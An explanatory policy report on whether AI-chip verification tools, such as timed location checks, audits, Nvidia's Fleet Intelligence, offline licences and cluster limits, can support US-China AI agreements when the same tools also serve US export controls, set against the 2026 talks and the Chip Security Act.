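# Can compute verification be trusted when it also serves export controls?

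## Two uses for the same tools

Compute verification means using the hardware that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on to check whether parties are keeping agreements about AI. "Compute" is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Researchers have proposed that rival states could use chip records, meters and inspections to check that the other side is keeping a promise, such as a limit on the size of new models. The United States wants to use many of the same tools to keep its most advanced chips out of China.

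Compute verification and export controls are awkward to combine in one tool. A Chinese official who lets a foreign monitoring device into a data centre has to consider everything it might reveal and who in Washington will see that information.

### Why compute can be counted

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's output improves, and nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. An AI chip does huge numbers of these operations at once, while an ordinary computer's central processor handles more varied tasks but far fewer at a time.

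Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, and a good chip can do 10¹⁵ a second at its peak but sustains 40% of that in practice. One chip would need about 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips, enough power and cooling to run them, and fast links between them so that they can constantly exchange results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reports that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, which amounts to about a millionfold increase.

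The same arithmetic also lets an inspector work backwards from a chip count to the most computing a country can have done. If a country has N chips, each sustaining at most r operations a second, then in t seconds it cannot have done more than N × r × t operations. A state with 5,000 of the chips in the example would need about 19 months for the run that 29,000 of them finish in 100 days. An inspector with a reliable count can therefore rule out some runs without reading any code.

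However, the bound is only as reliable as the count. Smuggled chips make it unreliable, and so does renting. The Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that depend on where hardware is. A limit set in operations also becomes less effective over time, since developers keep learning to get more out of each operation.

Still, the alternatives to verifying compute are worse. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, cannot yet prove much about a model to an outside party. Large clusters of chips are bulky and conspicuous. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so an inspector counting them would have few factories to start from.

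Suppliers can also withhold chips. The Board describes chips as "excludable" for this reason and lists this among the arguments for using compute, because it allows verification to be linked to enforcement. But the Board concedes that the same property makes compute contested, since some countries already enforce export controls on key hardware.

### Where the chips are, who has them, what they run

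Export controls are national rules that ban or require a license for the sale, transfer or remote use of listed goods, in this case advanced AI chips. Verification is how the parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. Both depend on some, but not all, of the same facts about chips.

An official enforcing export controls mostly wants to know where a chip is and who has it. If a chip licensed for shipment to one country turns up in another, somebody has probably diverted it. The Chip Security Act, a US measure, concerns this kind of location check. Customers can also rent time remotely on a chip that never moves, so the official has to find out who they are too. What the chip is computing matters less, except as a clue to whether the customer is the one named on the paperwork.

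The information an inspector needs depends on the agreement. A count of chips and their locations might be enough to verify a cap on the total number, provided they cover every party's territory and not only the chips that one party exported. A limit on training is harder to check because the same chips can both train a new model and answer users' questions, so the inspector has to learn something about the workload, meaning the computation that the chips are running. The Board's list of what an inspector might verify includes chip numbers, energy use, location, training data, developers' adherence to declared protocols, and whether a system serves a particular sector, such as health care or the military.

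People can do some of this through visits and audits. Software can keep logs that are hard to falsify, and the Board adds protection for whistleblowers. The overlap with export controls is greatest in hardware. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a security function in a chip or its firmware that reports on or limits the chip's use. Such a chip might produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, software or activity. A signed statement of the chip's location would be about as useful to a customs investigator as to a treaty inspector.

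Experts disagree widely about how soon any of this could work between rival states. The Board found that their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. It expects a realistic programme to start with simpler measures, such as self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails, while engineers develop the chips.

### Compliance findings, side information and denial

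Suppose two states agree not to train any model above a certain size, and one lets the other install tamper-detecting power meters in a data centre with 20,000 chips. The agreement requires only a compliance finding, meaning a yes or no answer on whether the site carried out a training run above the limit.

An analyst might also use the same meter readings to estimate how many chips are working, when a big project began, how often it broke down and how well the engineers keep the chips busy. All of this is side information, meaning anything a check reveals beyond whether the rule is being kept.

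The other use is denial, where a government uses the tool, or what it reveals, to cut a rival off from chips or computing services. If the inspectors also logged serial numbers, their government might trace the chips to a reseller in a third country and close that route. If the check relied on the chips' own firmware, the code that reports on a chip might also be able to stop it from running.

Whether information counts as a compliance finding or side information depends on the agreement. A chip's location is a finding under a rule about where chips may be, but side information under a rule about the size of training runs. In the second case, the location may still be quite valuable to someone planning a cyberattack or an air strike.

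Side information and denial can also occur separately. A supplier with a remote off-switch can deny a rival the use of its chips without learning anything from them, and a leaked location can do harm even if no chips are withheld. The two risks therefore need different remedies, such as better secrecy in the readings to prevent leaks and removal of the off-switch to prevent denial.

Denial is not always an abuse, since the parties might agree on it as a penalty. The Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and computing providers would confirm the notice before granting access. Only certified developers from participating countries would get large-scale compute, which would give others a reason to join. Some verification technologies could also prevent violations as well as detect them, which the Board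 counts as a benefit. A host, meaning the state whose facilities or chips are under inspection, may see the same feature as giving foreigners the power to cut off its compute. The risk for the host is that this power could be used in ways the agreement never authorised.

A host that expects to lose secrets or chips has reason to refuse a check even if it is keeping the agreement. The inspector learns very little from its refusal, because a host that was cheating would refuse too. The Board calls part of this problem the "transparency-security tradeoff" and thinks it is most acute where basic facts like location or computing capacity could reveal other sensitive information.

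A promise not to use verification readings for export controls gives the host only limited assurance. Once a reading leaves the building, the host cannot easily see how the inspector's government uses it. The officials who negotiate an agreement may be sincere but have no power over the colleagues who enforce export controls, or over whoever holds either job after the next election.

### The 2026 talks

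American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, mainly because generalist diplomats ran it rather than the bodies with technical knowledge or authority over advanced models.

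Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026, but accounts differ on what they agreed. China presented a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Asia Society noted that the United States had issued no parallel statement. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to launch talks. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that the two sides had discussed a dialogue in May but had not formalised it.

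On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry described the exchange on AI as the first dialogue of its kind "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So the safety talks began in the same process as the tariff negotiations, and Bessent led the American side of both.

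Days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two official texts side by side, and they nearly match. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on "risks and benefits", another exchange in November and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

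Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. As of 17 November, before the next talks, EconoTimes had found no public statement of who would staff the channel (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

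The two governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry welcomed the bilateral dialogue but said the United Nations should be the main channel (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026).

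Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they had not gone into what the minimum would be. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) focuses on the contrast between Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi's call for the technology to stay under human control.

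Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Neither side has explained how this would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent defended both the chip restrictions and the military understanding in a single interview, covered by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Beijing may find it harder to separate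 the two, since Lim and Kok report that it has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

The two governments have announced no agreement on verification. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, sums up the AI outcome of the earlier summits as an agreement to improve communication about risks. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan does not consider them arms control, because they come with no means of enforcement or verification.

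They were probably easier to agree on because they were modest. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that a notification system does not require strategic trust beforehand, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. Under such a system, each government decides what to report, which it could not do under verification.

The public descriptions of the Shenzhen understandings don't include a method of checking them either. Chip monitoring would be a poor way to check the military pledge, because a count of chips cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. It would be better suited to checking a limit on the size of training runs, because their size depends directly on compute. If the two governments ever define "minimum guardrails" to include such a limit, they will need a way to check it, and some of the most readily available tools will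 be the ones Washington wants for export controls.

There are three main views on whether such tools could support an agreement. The most sceptical is that their use in export controls disqualifies them, because a rival will treat every check as a step towards denying it compute. The most hopeful is that export controls will get workable tools built and paid for, and negotiators can adapt them to an agreement later. The third is that neither side should have to rely on the other's tools, and verification should use equipment that both sides build and inspect.

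## How a chip's location is checked, and what the check reveals

Location checks are closer to everyday use than the other tools. Location verification means any method of confirming where a chip is after its sale, and US officials want it so they can track chips that leave the country. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, has no reliable way of knowing where a chip goes after the first shipment. The article describes one deal in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

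*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours estimating a chip's distance by timing how long it takes to answer a message. This is much less precise than GPS, which can place a device to within a few metres, but a distant chip cannot answer sooner than the speed of light allows. According to the study, GPS signals are unreliable inside data centres, and cheap equipment can imitate them. Locating a chip by nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi networks has similar weaknesses.

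### Timing the reply

The check starts with a landmark, a server whose position the verifier already knows. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret that should never leave the hardware, and sends the signature back. The landmark uses the matching public key, which anyone may hold, to confirm that the reply came from that chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass the check by replaying an old reply.

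The landmark also measures how long the exchange took, which limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal had at most t/2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip can be no more than 100 × t km from the landmark.

Suppose a company ships a chip to Singapore, and a landmark there gets a signed reply from the chip in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 km of the landmark. If a smuggler had moved it to Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, the reply would have taken at least 26 milliseconds. The reply time therefore rules out Hong Kong, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are also within 500 km.

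Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, covering almost 300 km per millisecond, and a cautious verifier would use that figure because no smuggler can send a reply faster. At that speed, the 5-millisecond reply puts the chip within 750 km, and a reply from Hong Kong would still need at least 17 milliseconds. This larger radius matters more where permitted and forbidden territory are close together. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km apart. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in under 0.7 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

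Slow replies are harder to interpret because networks get congested and cables rarely run straight. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be, so a chip in the right place can reply slowly enough that it could also be in China. After some trials with real network timings, IAPS suspects that more than half of checks on nearby chips might fail for this reason under the stricter speed-of-light limit. A failed check therefore justifies looking again but is only weak evidence of smuggling.

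Using several landmarks narrows the chip's possible location to the area where all the circles overlap. With excellent landmark coverage, researchers have reduced the median error to under 10 km, although IAPS gives a range of 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods in general. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes an accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) at best to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is easily enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

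A successful check also doesn't show who controls the chip or what it is computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for a US company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would return the same reply in either case. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), another IAPS study, points out that the method also provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

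An inspector checking an AI agreement would also need a full count of a state's chips to cap its possible computing. Timed replies give only a minimum count, because chips don't respond if they are switched off, disconnected or made by a manufacturer outside the scheme. IAPS recommends combining the checks with a central registry of chips, which would at least show which registered chips had stopped responding.

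IAPS classifies opponents by how much they would spend on deception and how much they would mind getting caught. It puts treaty verification in the hardest class, where the opponent has large resources and does not fear discovery. IAPS thinks timing checks would probably deter most smugglers, but a technically advanced opponent could still manipulate them. The method depends on the private key staying in the chip and on the verifier knowing how fast the network can be. A state could undermine either condition much more easily than a shell company could.

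### Visits, videos and company reports

The low-tech alternative is for an auditor to visit the data centre and compare the chips' serial numbers with a list. Checking every chip would be slow, but the auditor can check a random sample instead. If 1,000 of a site's 20,000 chips are missing, an auditor who picks 60 serial numbers at random from the list has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

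The sample works only if the owner cannot prepare for it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a cheat could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but this is a good point about inspection rather than law. A smuggler could also borrow chips to replace the missing ones.

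Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video inspections, in which an auditor directs someone with a camera around the building, cost less but are easier to stage, and AI can now generate a convincing video of a server room. A company report, in which the owner or operator declares that it still has all its chips, is cheaper still. The report's value depends almost entirely on who makes the declaration and what they would lose by lying.

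CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, compares the options on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favours using timed replies for routine checks and physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Avellar suggests a similar combination. CSET is less enthusiastic about the benefits than IAPS. It expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the checks have "significant shortcomings" that policymakers have paid too little attention to.

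The two organisations also differ on cost. IAPS thinks a software-only system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". This may be partly because IAPS has in mind an early system for chips at particular risk of diversion, whereas CSET also assesses what it would take to make location checks part of national enforcement.

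### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already has software for this. It introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and describes it as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. By 30 November 2026, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that runs most AI). That day, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are relatively new cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

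The software uses communication delays and server telemetry to estimate where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Telemetry is the data a machine sends about its own condition, which in data centres commonly includes temperature, errors, power draw and how busy each chip is. Nvidia's description of the tool mentions only identity and location, so a cautious host would want the complete list of readings before installing it.

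Nvidia says that its customers do the verifying and BIS audits, which suggests that officials see evidence on request rather than through a continuous feed. Nvidia does not explain in the announcement what it receives or keeps. This may also matter to the cloud provider's own customers, because telemetry from the chips they rent can describe their work. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) covers the data that the service collects and what these customers should clarify.

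The requirement is company policy, and Nvidia has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News. It extends an approach that Nvidia had apparently begun in Southeast Asia. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The software is free. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the wider set of compliance measures to matter most to Nvidia's partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

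Each of these methods reveals something beyond a chip's location:

| Method | What it can confirm | Side information it may yield |
|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | A particular chip is within some distance of a landmark | When the chip is on and connected; signs that it has moved; with many chips and good precision, the position and rough size of a cluster |
| On-site audit | The sampled chips are in the building | Layout, power and cooling, other equipment, staff and security arrangements |
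| Video inspection | The same, less reliably | Whatever the camera passes, in a form that is easy to copy |
| Company report | The company states that it has its chips | Stock levels, customers, repairs and disposals, depending on the form |
| Fleet Intelligence | Identity and location, for a BIS audit | Depends on the telemetry; possibly how busy the chips are and when large jobs start |

Some of what a host would call side information is useful to a regulator. IAPS suggests that precise locations could help regulators find large clusters and roughly estimate the size of the model being trained, but thinks this would be impractical with errors above several kilometres. A coarse check therefore gives the host some protection and can still show that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

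CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. This would keep the readings independent of Nvidia's commercial interests, but a Chinese host would probably not regard a BIS-certified body as neutral.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some kind of location check a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the federal government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate gives little indication of what companies would pay.

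By July, legislators were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three and had needed only Scott's approval. The leaders were expected to release the combined bill within days, so as of 4 December the Chip Security Act was close to passage but not yet law.

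The most detailed guide to its likely contents is a version that Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan proposed for the House defence bill on 28 June, though the negotiators may have changed the wording since. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require every covered data-centre chip that goes abroad to have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to provide a reliable way to check whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the commerce secretary names.

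A chip security mechanism need not be in the chip. Huizenga lists periodic on-site audits or inventories, periodic statements from a reliable company that it has all its chips, and timed replies through a trusted landmark server. The secretary could also accept other methods that give "significant confidence", and requirements could vary by region and by company. Commerce could therefore comply with the law without using timed replies.

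If the bill becomes law this month with Huizenga's deadlines, the first report on suitable mechanisms will be due around July 2027, 210 days after enactment. Commerce would have to propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year, by December 2027. Rehman notes that the original bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement. A second assessment, of stronger mechanisms, would be due two years after enactment. The secretary could then take up to two more years to require them, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030.

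In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, doubted that even the basic measures would work, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff said the opposite in private, according to Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence has spread since then, which makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend but doesn't show how well the checks would work against customers trying to defeat them.

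The drafts differ on what companies would have to tell the government. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) would have required license holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The March 2026 committee version, which Rehman quotes, would require reports in more cases. Companies would have to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. Huizenga's June text sets the same condition but provides only that the final rule "may" include the reporting duty.

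The trigger for a report makes a large difference in practice. Under the 2025 draft, a chip that stopped responding would have needed a report only if there was credible information that something was wrong. Under the later versions, a continued failure to respond could itself be reportable. If chips that haven't moved fail timed checks as often as IAPS fears, BIS could receive many reports about them. IAPS presents location verification as a way for owners to make claims that others can check, with no "invasive, unilateral monitoring", but owners have less choice about making those claims once the law attaches consequences to a chip's failure to respond.

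Huizenga's drafts from both years would also let the secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The June text would allow the secretary to demand information for that record from almost anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, said of an earlier version that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, with no live feed to agencies. But the government could keep such a record without a live feed. The record would be valuable both to an arms-control inspector and to an official looking for the next reseller to blacklist.

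The Act's supporters often stress, correctly, that it doesn't require a kill switch, a function that disables a chip remotely. Under Huizenga's June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts a chip to certain places. Read literally, this clause doesn't prohibit the secretary from choosing to require them.

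The clause also leaves the secretary's other export-control powers intact. The later assessment of stronger mechanisms would cover ways of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, which is a broader aim than locating them. A foreign buyer therefore could not rely on this clause to rule out kill switches, though none of this shows that Commerce plans to require them.

### Licences that expire and limits on clusters

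A location check on its own leaves the chip running, whatever the result. IAPS describes how a regulator could go further with "region locking", which would disable a chip if its owner couldn't verify its location. Printer manufacturers similarly make cartridges that work only in one part of the world. For AI chips, the high rate of false alarms would be a serious problem, because a congested network could shut down an honest customer's data centre.

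An offline licence would restrict a chip without anyone needing to know where it is. The issuer signs a short digital message that permits a particular chip to run for a set time or number of operations. The owner can carry the message into the data centre on a memory stick, so the chip never has to connect to an outside network. The chip checks the signature, counts down its allowance and, when that reaches zero, stops or slows until it receives a new licence. The counter must resist tampering, or the owner could reset it.

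Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips, each with a 90-day licence, and the renewal dates are spread evenly. If the issuer stops renewing the licences, about 110 chips stop working each day. Half are out of service after 45 days and all of them after 90. The issuer can therefore disable the chips without sending a shutdown command or even being able to reach them.

Offline licences can reveal little about how chips are used. The issuer has to know which chips need their licences renewed, but not where they are or what they are computing. If the licence counts operations, the issuer can also tell from the frequency of renewals how heavily the owner uses the chips. A data centre might therefore reveal less under offline licensing than under regular location checks, but be much more vulnerable to losing the use of its chips if the issuer refuses renewal.

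Cluster limits instead restrict the connections between chips, which large training runs depend on. They let each chip communicate at full speed within a small approved group but slow its links to everything else. IAPS mentions a related proposal by Kulp and colleagues to reduce a chip's interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. In IAPS's version, the slowdown would be temporary, lasting until the owner showed that a suspicious chip was doing legitimate work.

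Suppose a training run is spread across many groups of eight chips. In each step, a group computes for 10 seconds and then sends 100 gigabytes of results to the others. At 50 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes 2 seconds and the whole step takes 12. If the limit cuts the link to 0.5 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes 200 seconds and the step takes 210. A run that would have lasted 100 days would last almost five years.

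A model small enough to fit in one group could still answer users at nearly full speed, since questions and answers contain little data. A cluster limit can therefore hold back large training runs without anyone inspecting the workload. But it would also slow scientific simulations that need many connected chips, and it would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication between groups.

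The danger to the buyer depends on whether anyone can change the limit after the sale. If the manufacturer fixes the limit permanently in the hardware, the chips don't need to send any reports, and the buyer knows in advance what they can do. If the manufacturer can change the limit through firmware, it could allow larger groups of chips for customers who prove that they are keeping an agreement, but it could also shrink a customer's groups during a trade dispute.

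## The case that export-control use disqualifies the tools

The most sceptical view is based on the tools' purpose. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended location verification as a way to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". The same passage, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reproduces, gives the reason as "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource". A Chinese official could conclude from this public document alone that Washington sees chip tracking as a means of denial.

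*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that early interest in controlling compute was about preventing anyone from misusing AI, but that around 2021 and 2022 it turned into a plan to slow down China in particular. The sweeping export controls of October 2022 followed. The essay contends that US policy "has blocked—and will continue to preclude—progress" on an international safety regime, because no guardrails can be globally acceptable without China. The Chinese embassy in Washington was blunter in July 2026, telling the United States to "stop politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, as Chow reported.

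### From locating a chip to disabling it

Applied to verification, the argument is roughly that one rival designed the tools to hold back the other, and chose what they measure and who receives the readings for that purpose. A chip that reports its location has to run code that the supplier trusts and exchange messages with an outside server. Whoever controls that code could later add a function that disables the chip. A country that fills its data centres with such chips therefore depends on its rival's goodwill for as long as it uses them.

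An importer already depends on its supplier, but remote control would make the dependence much worse. Ordinary export controls block new shipments, but chips that have already arrived keep working. Suppose a country has a million imported chips and buys another 300,000 a year. A sales ban would cut off the 300,000, while a remote shutdown could also disable the million, all at once and perhaps during a crisis.

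Sceptics can object even if they accept that a shutdown is unlikely. Suppose Chinese officials value an AI agreement at 10 units and would count losing their installed chips as a loss of 200. They should then refuse any tool that raises the chance of that loss by more than 5 percentage points, because 5% of 200 is 10. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why American assurances have to be very convincing, including about future administrations.

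The weakest step in the argument is from locating chips to disabling them, because a timed location check requires no code that can stop a chip from computing. But if the supplier can install new firmware, what a chip can do today is a poor guide to what it will do next year. The host could refuse all updates, but would then miss security fixes too.

### The H20 summons

China's government made a version of this argument in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to stay within earlier US export limits. The US government banned its sale in April and reversed the ban that summer. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways into the chip) in the H20.

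The regulator's notice, which Geopolitechs translates in full, cited US lawmakers' calls for exported chips to have "tracking and location" features. The regulator added that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technology was already mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also mentioned the lawmakers' demand. The regulator didn't name a bill, but Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) described the passage as an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act.

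So the regulator linked tracking directly to shutdown, as sceptics do. However, it didn't describe a specific flaw in the H20, and it attributed the shutdown claim to unnamed experts. The notice is good evidence that Beijing associates location checks with remote control, but it does little to show that the H20 was capable of either.

The immediate legal threat to Nvidia was small. According to Geopolitechs, a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and any fines would probably not exceed 500,000 yuan. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. Geopolitechs expected a review of Nvidia to remain likely if Washington kept pushing for location checks.

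Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In a longer reply in August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that its chips "do not and should not" have such functions. It compared a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip, and its backdoor undermined users' confidence.

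Nvidia was addressing Washington as much as Beijing, since it was arguing against American proposals for kill switches. It also had sales to protect in both countries. But the company and the Chinese regulator agree that a remote kill switch is a security risk.

Nvidia made an exception for optional software that customers control, such as tools for diagnostics and performance monitoring. Its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States makes that exception harder to rely on. The software will no longer be optional for those companies, although it isn't a secret backdoor, because they will know it is there. A supplier's denial also can't prove that a chip has no hidden functions, and testing for them is difficult.

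### Trackers in the packaging

Also in August 2025, Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation. Five others in the supply chain knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips.

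The trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, two people described large trackers on the shipping boxes and smaller ones hidden inside the packaging and even the servers. Smugglers knew about the trackers. Two resellers in China said they regularly searched diverted shipments for them, and US prosecutors quoted a message in which one alleged smuggler told another to look carefully for a tracker.

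Hiding a tracker in a suspected smuggler's shipment is fairly ordinary police work. Reuters found a court decision about a tracker that US customs officers had put in a crate of export-controlled equipment in 1985. The devices followed boxes in transit and were not features of the chips. Using them doesn't show that a government would abuse an inspection that another state had agreed to.

More worrying for a host, manufacturers may not know about trackers in their own shipments. Dell said it was "not aware" of any government initiative to put trackers in its shipments, and a source told Reuters that agents can install them without a company's knowledge. Dell's statement and the reports of trackers in its servers could therefore both be true. Even a host that trusted a manufacturer completely would have to consider what someone might have added in transit.

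### The remote-access rule

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 is more recent evidence for the sceptics. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, pointed out that until then, a Chinese firm that couldn't import Nvidia's top chips could rent time on them in Thailand or Malaysia without breaking US law. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, connects the rule with the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

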